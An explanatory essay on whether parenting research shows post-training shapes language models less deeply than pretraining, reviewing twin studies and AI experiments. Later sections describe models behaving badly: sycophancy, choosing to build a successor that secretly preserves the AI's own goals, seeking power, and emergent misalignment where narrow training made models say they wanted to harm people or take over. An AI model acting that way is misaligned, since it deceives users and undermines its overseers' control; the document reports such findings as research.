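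Scarr's claim is true by definition if the normal range means all the homes that do no lasting harm. To test the claim, researchers have to decide which homes are normal before they look at how the children turned out.

More than six months in a Romanian institution is outside any reasonable definition of a normal upbringing. A shorter stay followed by a good home seems to have little lasting effect. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that the raised risk was almost entirely confined to children with more than six months of deprivation. Beyond six months, a longer stay made no clear difference to ADHD. The adult rate was 34 percent after 6 to 24 months and 23 percent after more than 24 months, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the children entered institutions in early infancy, so those who stayed longer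 were also older when they left. The study therefore can't show whether the length of the deprivation or the age at which it ended matters more.

The same children provide some support for Scarr at the other end of the range, among good homes. In *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, whose latest data are still from the young-adult assessment, Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) say that earlier work found little evidence that differences between the adoptive families affected these outcomes. They think this is probably because nearly all the families functioned well. The result fits the idea that good homes are interchangeable, but it doesn't show how much worse a home could be before the children suffered.

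Homes with violence, addiction or long-term neglect fall between these extremes, and the evidence on them is less precise. Swedish children adopted out of high-risk families did better than their siblings who stayed. In BMJ Group's *Findings lend support to the lasting impact of improving early life conditions* (2026), the researcher Anna Chorniy concludes that early surroundings matter particularly for children in adversity. In the British twin study, leaving out families with maltreatment nearly halved the link between a mother's affection and her child's agreeableness.

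Roughly a fifth of the children in the British study were maltreated. If that rate held for all children, and maltreatment always affected both siblings in a home, a shift of one standard deviation in a trait would add about 14 percentage points to C. That is too large to fit the results of most twin and adoption studies of personality, provided their samples include these families. A shift of half a standard deviation would add only about 4 points, which those studies could easily miss. Maltreatment this common could therefore have a moderate lasting effect on the personality of each child who suffers it, even though C is close to zero.

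## The argument from parenting to language models

A chatbot's polite, helpful manner comes largely from post-training. If post-training resembles upbringing, the twin and adoption findings seem to suggest that this manner is only a thin layer over whatever the model learned in pretraining. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Upbringing leaves little lasting mark on adult personality.
2. Post-training is to a language model what upbringing is to a child, and pretraining is to the model what genes are to the child.
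3. So post-training shapes a model's behavior less deeply than pretraining does.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because no published source appears to state all three steps. Writers on AI use the steps separately, and several use them to support other conclusions. The evidence supports the first premise as long as "upbringing" means the differences between ordinary homes. The second premise and the step to the conclusion are much weaker.

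### Learning under inborn rewards

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, believes that people learn their goals and habits during their lives, and he thinks this naturally leads to parents having little effect on adult personality. Someone once told him that parents do have little effect, and that people therefore can't be learning their goals and habits during their lives.

Byrnes's account relies on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. The reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. He argues that in people this rule is inborn and varies with their genes. Over a lifetime, people drift toward the habits that best suit their own reward function. Identical twins have nearly the same reward function, so they drift toward similar habits even if they grow up apart.

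In his view, the two beliefs seem contradictory only to someone who assumes that parents control a child's rewards and that learning stops in adulthood. He rejects both assumptions. Parents might praise a child a few times a day, sometimes because they missed some misbehavior, and the child may not enjoy the praise. But a child who finds defiant thoughts satisfying is rewarded by each one, perhaps 3,000 times a day.

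Adults also keep learning. They move, change jobs and fall in love, and so try out ways of living that they hadn't seen, or had found unappealing, in their parents' home. Byrnes points out that American opinion on gay marriage changed enormously, which could not have happened if people were stuck with what they learned as children. He accepts exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

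This account fits IQ and conduct problems well, since the home affects both in childhood and hardly at all later, but it fits personality less well. If people settle into whatever suits their inborn rewards, identical twins should become more alike with age, but their personalities become less alike. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that this may be because there are so many ways to live that a lifetime is too short to get from one to another. Twins could then settle into different lives that suit them about equally well. If so, some experiences have lasting effects, even if the differences between ordinary homes rarely do.

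### Miller's critique of shard theory

Shard theory is an account of how human values form. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it to help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They propose that most of the brain's circuits start out largely random and that fairly simple inborn reward circuits then train them. On this account, human values are the many situation-specific habits, or "shards", that result from this training.

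In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory comes close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He notes that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, and that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He took shard theory to imply that heritability should fall with age, because genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience takes over from there.

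Pope replied that he would expect genes to account for about half of the variance in values. The reward circuits keep operating throughout life, so their influence can grow. He compared this to a reinforcement-learning program, which behaves randomly at first but increasingly reflects its reward function as it trains. Byrnes gave the example of a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing. If she never hears the case for such politics during a sheltered childhood, she won't support them then, but she may well do so once she hears it as an adult.

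Byrnes also pointed out that a person may like a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river and thousands of other things. Genes that affect taste or the sense of beauty help explain why the person came to like them, even though nobody has a separate gene for each.

Pope and Byrnes have the better case on heritability, which concerns differences between people and doesn't show whether a trait is learned. Miller's evidence is also more mixed than he suggests. The shared environment explains far more of the variance in party identification than genes do, and the heritability of personality falls with age. Since a trait can be both heritable and learned, we can't assume that what a language model learns late is shallow just because it is learned, or that pretraining resembles genes just because its effects go deep.

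### Raising models like children

A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, treats parenting as an example of training that works. On this view, parents raise decent children because they understand children's inductive biases, or how they tend to generalize from limited experience. Parents can reward behavior in a child that they wouldn't want to see in an adult, and early nudges can help the child avoid heavy drug use years later. The contributor argues that developers should likewise study how models generalize, instead of looking only for a reward that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue without limit.

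This assumes that parenting has a lasting influence, which contradicts the first premise. A skeptical reader replied that parents mostly succeed without understanding any such thing, by passing on half of their genes and raising their children in surroundings like their own. The reader also guessed that if someone paid parents to raise children who love playing the piano, about 35 percent of the children might love it, compared with 3 percent otherwise. That guess is compatible with the twin findings, since hardly any parents in those studies made such an effort. The advice to developers may be sound, but ordinary parents' success is poor evidence for it.

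In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the argument about parenting. He thinks a model's nurture, which he defines as the training data and the way developers train on them, matters more than its nature. Nature here includes the model's hardware, its network design and the procedure that adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. He points out that someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will write about ancient Rome does better to read about ancient Rome than to study the chatbot's weights. He concludes that the job of alignment researchers is essentially to be good parents.

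Byrnes objected that a model could have a human childhood only if programmers first gave it something like the inborn drive that makes children play with other children. A rock raised by a loving family would just sit there, and a chess program that could move around the same house would look for a chessboard and then play against itself for ten years. Viteri agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought they would need to add only a little.

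Both are partly right. Viteri is right that the text a language model learns from determines most of what it can write, but it doesn't follow that raising a model like a child would make it turn out like one. He also counts pretraining as nurture, which conflicts with the second premise.

### Pretraining as genes

Pretraining can be compared to genes because it comes first and builds most of the model. Assistants made from the same base model start out identical, as identical twins do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*. A network with billions of adjustable weights can't learn much from occasional rewards if it starts from scratch. Evolution solved this problem for animals, and developers solve it by pretraining networks on huge numbers of internet documents.

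But evolution passes on something quite different from what pretraining produces. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* reports Patel's point that everything evolution passes on must fit into a few gigabytes of DNA. Patel thinks evolution therefore gives people a way of learning but little or no knowledge. Pretraining gives a model an enormous amount of knowledge that no baby is born with, such as how to continue a text in Polish or what Lutherans believe.

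If pretraining counts as genes, then a model's language and its knowledge of religion are "genetic", although in human studies these are among the clearest effects of the environment.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He suggested that the same is true of reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of post-training. If he is right, the boundary between genes and upbringing doesn't fall between pretraining and post-training.

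Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that pretraining has similarities to both evolution and childhood but no real human counterpart. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows far less, but somehow knows it more deeply.

### Architecture as genes and pretraining as culture

If genes mainly provide a way of learning, their closest counterpart in a language model is its architecture (the design of its network) together with its learning rule. Amodei told Patel that models are much more like blank slates than people are. Models start as random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Byrnes adds that even a random network has some built-in structure, because its designers decide which layers connect to which.

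Pretraining then corresponds to culture, meaning the language, facts and customs that children pick up from everyone around them. This is a more natural match, but it removes the support for the argument, because pretraining and post-training are now both parts of the environment. Twin studies compare the effects of genes with those of the environment, and can't show whether an earlier environment has a deeper effect than a later one. Applying their result anyway would imply that architecture matters more than all of the training. That can't be right, because a network with random weights produces gibberish whatever its architecture.

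Other evidence about people is mixed on whether early or late experience has more lasting effects. People often keep their first language for life, and spending more than six months in a Romanian institution as a child had effects that years in a good home did not undo. But most differences between identical twins in early childhood fade, while those they acquire as adults tend to persist. The twin pattern would suggest that post-training has a more lasting effect on a language model than earlier training, since it comes last.

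### Pretraining as the peer group

Harris's theory that children learn how to behave from other children suggests another comparison, in which pretraining corresponds to a child's peers and post-training to its parents. Pretraining text comes from millions of people who weren't trying to raise the model, while post-training comes from a developer with definite ideas about how it should turn out. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says that developers train models by having them imitate humans, not by evolution. Amodei has written, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood reproduces, that models inherit many humanlike motivations or "personas" from pretraining.

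Unlike the comparison with genes, this one reflects the fact that children and models both learn language from many people. However, in Harris's theory, children don't copy everyone. Steven Pinker says her theory began when she realized that teenagers aren't trying to become like adults. If they were, they would be sorting laundry and doing their taxes instead of shoplifting nail polish. They want to be different from adults, so they take their norms from other teenagers. A base model belongs to no such group, and it learns to predict everyone who appears in its data, including both teenagers and adults.

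The analogy between parents and developers also reverses the order of influences. Joseph, the Polish boy in Missouri, learned his parents' language first and his classmates' later, and the later one prevailed outside the home. A language model is first pretrained on text by many people, and its developer shapes its behavior afterward, in post-training. If Joseph's case shows that later surroundings can prevail over earlier ones, it is a reason to expect post-training to prevail over pretraining.

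The problems of the original theory also apply to the comparison. The evidence that peers shape personality, as opposed to speech and everyday behavior, is weak. Caplan also objects in *Harris' Major Malfunction* that parents largely determine who their children's peers are. This objection applies even more strongly to developers, who decide which text goes into pretraining, so a strong effect of the "peer group" would still be an effect of their choices.

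### Differences between people and layers within a model

The conclusion would not follow even if upbringing and post-training matched perfectly. The human finding is about how much of the variation between people parenting explains, which is different from how large an effect parenting has on a person. "Less deeply" compares two stages of training within a single model.

Suppose researchers score assistants from many companies for politeness. Before post-training, the base models' scores have a standard deviation of 1. Post-training adds 10 points on average, but because every company wants a polite assistant, the size of the increase varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent, the total variance is

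1² + 0.5² = 1.25.

Pretraining accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance in politeness, and post-training for 20 percent. Yet post-training has made the average model more polite by ten times the standard deviation of the base models. If the researchers instead tested ten assistants that one company had made from the same base model, pretraining would account for none of the variance. The percentages depend on which models the researchers compare, and they don't measure how deeply either stage of training shapes a model.

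A deep change might mean one that is hard to undo, or one that persists in situations unlike those in training. Twin studies of ordinary families measure neither. Harris's claim that children don't carry behavior learned at home into other settings is closer to the second meaning. If the same were true of language models, a model would behave well only in situations resembling its post-training. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it comes from Harris's theory, not from the twin correlations, and the evidence for her claim in children is mixed.

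### Who sets the rewards

Byrnes illustrates how little control parents have with an example about AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In the example, a version of AlphaZero learns Go only by playing against hired people. Those people would certainly affect how it plays, because it would learn to exploit their weaknesses, but it wouldn't imitate them or do what they wanted. To teach it a particular move, they would have to lose on purpose whenever it made that move, and even this would teach it nothing if it was already certain to win.

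He thinks parents are in much the same position as the hired players. Developers have a far easier task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training, people compare two answers and mark the better one, and training then makes similar answers more likely. In his reply to *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes calls the differences from human parenting "enormous". Parents can't directly access a child's reward centers, and they can't read the child's deepest thoughts, which they would need to do to use that access well.

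Developers can't fully read a model's thoughts either, and Byrnes accepts that they resemble parents in this respect. Just as parents who punish stealing may teach a child only to avoid getting caught, developers who reward answers that look honest may get a model that is good at looking honest. Developers' control over rewards is therefore a good reason to expect large effects on what a model does, but a weaker reason to expect the model to act for the reasons they intended.

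The scale of post-training has also grown. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people say online, companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He added that reinforcement learning produces relatively little learning for the computing power it uses, so the larger scale wouldn't make its effects deeper, but it does make post-training hard to dismiss as a minor final step.

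### After release

In Byrnes's account, parents' influence fades because grown children keep learning in places their parents don't control, guided by inborn rewards. Most language models, by contrast, learn nothing lasting from their conversations after release. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

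A released model is therefore more like a child who never leaves home than like an adult. If researchers could study people only during childhood, they would find large effects of the home on conduct and moderate effects on IQ, and would never see those effects disappear. The reason to expect the effects of upbringing to fade doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed.

There are exceptions. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, trains its Composer model on real users' interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting changes to the weights after release may be closer than most people assume. Other systems change while their weights stay the same. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* mentions some that store memories or revise their own instructions. Models also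 adapt within a single long conversation, so fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behavior.

If it becomes common for models to keep learning after release, something like the fading of parents' influence could follow. Transformer warns that with enough updates, even well-meaning users would probably make a model forget its initial training. The process would differ from the one Byrnes describes in people, because a model has no inborn rewards to draw it back toward its pretraining. Where it drifted would depend on what the new training rewarded, which in Cursor's case the company decides.

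### Beyond ordinary practice

The human findings apply to the normal range of parenting, and the Romanian studies show that they don't hold far outside it. Parents can't do much better than the top of that range, because they have limited time and skill and only indirect influence over what a child finds rewarding. Developers have much more freedom. They can grade millions of answers, discard a model that turns out badly, and start again from an exact copy of the base model. They can also change the pretraining data so that later training has less to correct.

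One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion speculated that a skilled and unscrupulous trainer with similar powers over a human, such as hidden devices to stimulate the brain's reward centers, could probably make someone care about an entirely new cause within a week. Nobody has tried this, and the week is a guess. But the example shows why evidence about parents who use praise and grounding can't set a limit on what more direct methods could achieve.

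Byrnes thinks that if developers could see a model's innermost plans and reward it exactly when those plans were good, they would eventually get a model with the values they wanted. They can't do this today. Still, even a solid finding that current post-training is shallow would apply only to current methods.

### What survives

The findings about parenting give almost no support to the claim that post-training is shallow. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from studying language models.

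The parenting research does support a more modest lesson, that a trainer's effort and good intentions are poor evidence of what a learner has learned. Parents put years of effort into their children's characters, and much of it has no lasting effect that twin and adoption studies can detect. Developers have better tools than parents, but the lesson applies to them too, and it is a reason to test models in situations that post-training didn't cover.

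The methods of behavioral genetics apply to language models better than its results do. Developers can copy a base model exactly and give each copy different post-training, which amounts to separating identical twins at birth, without the doubts about late separation or similar homes that affect twin studies. They can also give two different base models exactly the same post-training data, creating the "identical environmental twins" that Turkheimer said nobody could create with people. In cross-tuning, researchers train two base models on each other's post-training data to check whether a behavior follows the base model or the data.

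## Experiments that separate pretraining from post-training

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the closest thing to an adoption study of language models. It introduced cross-tuning, in which two base models swap post-training data.

### Swapping the tuning data

The behaviors were 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgment. To test for anchoring, for example, the researchers asked a model how much of a company's testing equipment it would allocate to a new protocol, both with and without first mentioning a figure of 74 percent. The model scored above zero on a scale from −1 to 1 if mentioning the figure raised its answer.

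Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, is a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. Flan, which T5's developers had used, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer form. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, and so produced twelve models.

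The bias scores of two models with the same base were 1.18 units apart on average, and those of two models with different bases were 1.33 apart. The silhouette score divides this kind of gap by the larger distance, which gives about 0.1 here. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the grouping is no better than an arbitrary one.

| Models grouped by | Average score per bias | Scores on single scenarios | Llama-2 and Mistral models |
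|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The last column comes from six models that outside groups had made by tuning Llama-2 or Mistral on either Tulu-2 or a second set of chatbot conversations. In all three comparisons, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same tuning data. When a program sorted the OLMo and T5 models into two groups without information about their origins, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

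The pattern differs from one bias to another, as these averages over the three seeds show.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, a change of answer when only the wording changes, varies with the base model. So does belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Loss aversion varies with the tuning data instead.

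### Base model, data and chance

The base model corresponds to genes in a twin study, the tuning data to the shared environment, and the seed to the nonshared environment. Itzhak and colleagues published every model's score on every bias, so the variance can be divided in the same way. Summed over the 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 20 percent of the variance among the twelve models, the tuning data for about 13 percent, the interaction between the two for 11 percent, and the seed for the remaining 56 percent. With so few models, even a factor with no effect would account for about 7 percent by chance.

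The base model therefore matters about twice as much as the data once we subtract chance, but the seed matters more than either. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias. Like identical twins raised together, these models had the same base and the same data, but one had the opposite bias from the other two. Some of the variation attributed to the seed is measurement error, as is some of the variation that twin studies attribute to the nonshared environment.

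Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining and that the seed only adds some noise. They note that scores averaged over three seeds correlate with those of the developers' own fully tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. But a company releases one model rather than an average of three, and knowing that model's base would leave most of its biases unexplained.

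### Limits of the swap

These percentages describe two base models and two datasets, and would change with others. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining. T5 reads text with one network and writes it with another, whereas OLMo uses a single network for both. Some of the apparent effect of pretraining may therefore come from architecture. The replication with Llama-2 and Mistral helps because their architectures are much more alike, although six models are very few.

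To save money, the researchers used low-rank tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Either choice could have made the tuning data look less important. Tuning all the weights of the Llama-2 and Mistral models gave a similar result, so low-rank tuning is probably not the whole explanation.

Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was meant to make a model more or less prone to framing effects. Studying these biases is like asking whether a home affects a trait the parents never think about, rather than something they care about, such as education or religion. Developers do train for an assistant's manners and values, but Itzhak and colleagues tested neither, and their models had no reinforcement learning.

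### When the training data contain opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, trained copies of each on different tuning data, and tracked how the opinions in their answers changed. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as for, against or neutral on the issue.

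Most of the change came quickly during supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration within the first 9 percent of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly became more neutral but moved 15 points toward support. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

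Preference optimization, the next stage, trains a model to favor the better of two answers. It changed the models' opinions very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard datasets usually differ in style but express much the same values. When they wrote pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raised support for immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned toward supporting it. Another method, which penalizes a model for departing from its earlier behavior, still had almost no effect.

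Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so their results don't show how much of a model's opinions pretraining explains. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to a full comparison because they gave three base models the same five courses of post-training. The training data were survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to disagree, and they varied the share of answers from each group in steps of ten percentage points.

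When the data leaned toward one group, the models leaned further toward it. How much further depended more on the course of post-training than on the base model, the reverse of the ranking in Itzhak and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible if base models matter most for behavior that the tuning data don't address. On survey questions that the training hadn't covered, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction, but less.

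Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is an intermediate case, since developers rarely train for it on purpose. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 model families from pretraining to the finished assistant. During pretraining, a model's reactions to pressure from a user add little to a prediction of where the finished assistant will give in. These reactions become informative only in post-training. But a pretrained model's answers without any pressure can explain 30 to 45 percent of the pattern of where the finished assistant gives in. The tendency to give in therefore seems to come from post-training, though pretraining partly determines where it appears.

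### Speech models that lose a first language

Earlier training can still have an effect after later training has overridden it. Children adopted from abroad usually forget their first language, but Korean-born adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean unusually fast as adults. The usual explanation is that the young brain has a critical period when experience leaves a lasting trace. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system that never matures would show the same effect.

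Researchers trained speech-recognition models on one language, such as German, and then abruptly switched them to another, such as French. Within 4,000 training steps, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 percent, about the same as with scrambled audio. By the end of training, accuracy on French was 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for models trained only on French.

The researchers then taught German to both kinds of model. The "adoptees" reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8 percent fewer than models that had started with English, so the advantage came from having started with German in particular. The traces were in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. Replacing those four with layers from a French-only model removed much of the advantage.

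Plantinga and colleagues think the lowest layers resist change because everything above depends on them. Higher layers have less built on them, so later training can overwrite them more easily. If language models are similar, pretraining could have a lasting effect on how a model represents words but much less on its manners. That is a guess, because nobody knows whether an assistant's politeness is more like a speech sound or vocabulary.

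The experiment also trained the model on the first language for a few thousand steps and on the second for many more, whereas a language model's first phase of training is usually by far its longest. But longer training on the first language didn't reliably leave a stronger trace. In three of the four language pairs that the researchers checked, the trace peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 steps and then declined slightly.

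Liu and colleagues found that training history has a similar hidden effect in language models. Some of their models leaned Republican after both the first and the last stage of training, while others started neutral and picked up the same lean later. When the researchers tried to remove the lean by changing the models' weights, one method flipped 20 percent of the answers in the first group and 36 percent in the second. Two assistants that behave alike may therefore react differently to further training.

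### Changing pretraining and keeping post-training the same

A direct way to test pretraining's influence is to vary the pretraining data and then give every model the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and behaving well in the other's.

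Each of the test's thousands of scenarios had two options, such as building a successor that serves the developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the AI's own. Before post-training, the models chose the bad option at these rates.

| Text in pretraining | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
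| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised tuning and preference optimization. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25, so most of the difference remained.

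Two results don't fit the simple view that early lessons last. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that many examples of bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for post-training to target. The timing of the good documents also mattered little. After post-training, models that got them throughout pretraining chose the bad option 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models that got them only in the last 1 percent of base training.

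That last stretch contained about 500 million words and word fragments of added documents, far less than the roughly 4 billion in the supervised tuning that followed, so the length of pretraining can't explain why the documents' influence lasted. The reason may be that post-training hardly touched the same subject. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, while the scenarios were about deception and seeking power. Post-training that targeted deception might have closed the gap.

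The researchers also did not train the models with reinforcement learning. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so they had enough computing time for only one run per condition. The good documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

Whether a model's earlier values survive post-training seems to depend on what the post-training teaches. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a Llama model first learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents and then went through ordinary post-training. Training it to be helpful eroded the compassion, but training it to write code did not.

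### Do models spring back?

People most often cite *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that pretraining's influence persists. The paper argues that models are elastic, meaning that further tuning tends to return them to the behavior they had after pretraining.

The theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. A model with limited capacity can't fit all of its data perfectly, so training favors the largest dataset. When the model is then trained on new data, its fit to each old dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the post-training data, a small amount of new training should worsen the model's fit to the post-training data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

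To test whether models resist post-training, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during supervised tuning and trained them on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower error than the reverse. But the gap was sometimes tiny, as with errors of 0.1719 and 0.1721. The errors may also differ because an earlier copy's answers are easier to predict.

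In the second test, the researchers tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models that had seen the most positive reviews turned negative fastest and ended up the most negative. The same happened with safe answers followed by unsafe ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

This result needs explaining because if a model simply followed its latest training, all of the models would have turned negative, but extra positive training should have slowed them down. Still, Ji and colleagues trained the models to write negative reviews, so a model that does so afterward hasn't necessarily returned to its pretrained state. A better sign of elasticity is Qi and colleagues' finding, cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), that training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, even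 though nobody was training the model to give unsafe answers.

The theory also leaves out the order of training, because it describes a model that has fitted all of its data together. In practice, order matters. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised tuning could remove an opinion from the first round however strong it was, with no sign of springing back. When the second round used DPO instead, the models kept much more of their earlier opinion. How much a model retains from earlier training therefore depends on the method of later training as well as on the amount of data.

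### A cast of characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest how pretraining could supply most of an assistant's personality while post-training still has large effects. In their account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate the many kinds of people and characters in its data. Post-training then picks out and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

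On this view, a small change to the model can cause a large change in behavior, much as an actor can switch roles without learning to act again. Pretraining determines which characters are available and post-training selects the one the user meets, so it would make little sense to ask which phase has the deeper influence.

Some of the evidence comes from features inside the models, which are patterns of network activity that correspond to traits such as sarcasm or secrecy. The same features are active when a base model reads about a sarcastic person and when an assistant is being sarcastic. One pattern that marks a model as an assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features that post-training creates may be harder to interpret, so researchers could be missing them.

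Two tests outside normal conversations bear on whether post-training affects behavior in situations unlike those it covered. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation. It continued with lines from a programming file, as a base model might. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

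Post-training had taught Claude how to answer users, but here the effect also appeared when Claude wrote the user's lines. The poem request shows, though, that the effect can disappear when nothing resembles a conversation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that a small amount of late training can change behavior far beyond the subject of that training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then said they wanted to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Later studies found the same effect in several families of models, even when training adjusted only a tiny set of added weights.

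Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write insecure code. Someone who slips security flaws into a program without being asked is probably malicious, or at least careless, so the training makes the Assistant more like that person. If this explanation is right, the harm should disappear when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions, and experiments have found that it does.

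If that is right, the misbehavior draws on characters from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports this with experiments on four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent after the harmful training. Adjusting features in misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1 percent. The researchers looked for the source of these features in a substitute collection of text, because the models' pretraining data are not public.

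Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the base model's internal representation. The model gave worse answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behavior across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another. Other researchers think a broad change is easier for training to find than a narrow one, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as still open.

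The dispute matters because it affects how widely we should expect post-training to change a model's behavior. If the model adopts a new character, the change should show up wherever that character appears, but if Li and colleagues are right, it should fade as situations become less like the training. Their correlation is strong evidence of fading, although a malicious character might also show more readily in some conversations than in others. Pretraining plays a role under both explanations, because Li and colleagues made their predictions from the base model's representations.

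Harris claimed that children don't carry what they learn at home into other settings, and some misaligned models behave similarly. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which misaligned models were trained further on harmless data. The models then passed general tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training data. A developer who ran only the general tests would have concluded that the later training had replaced what the models learned from the harmful data.

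### After reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments stop after supervised tuning or preference optimization, but companies now follow those stages with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The closest evidence on what reinforcement learning adds comes from *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They gave the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised tuning, then compared the resulting models with the versions Google had released.

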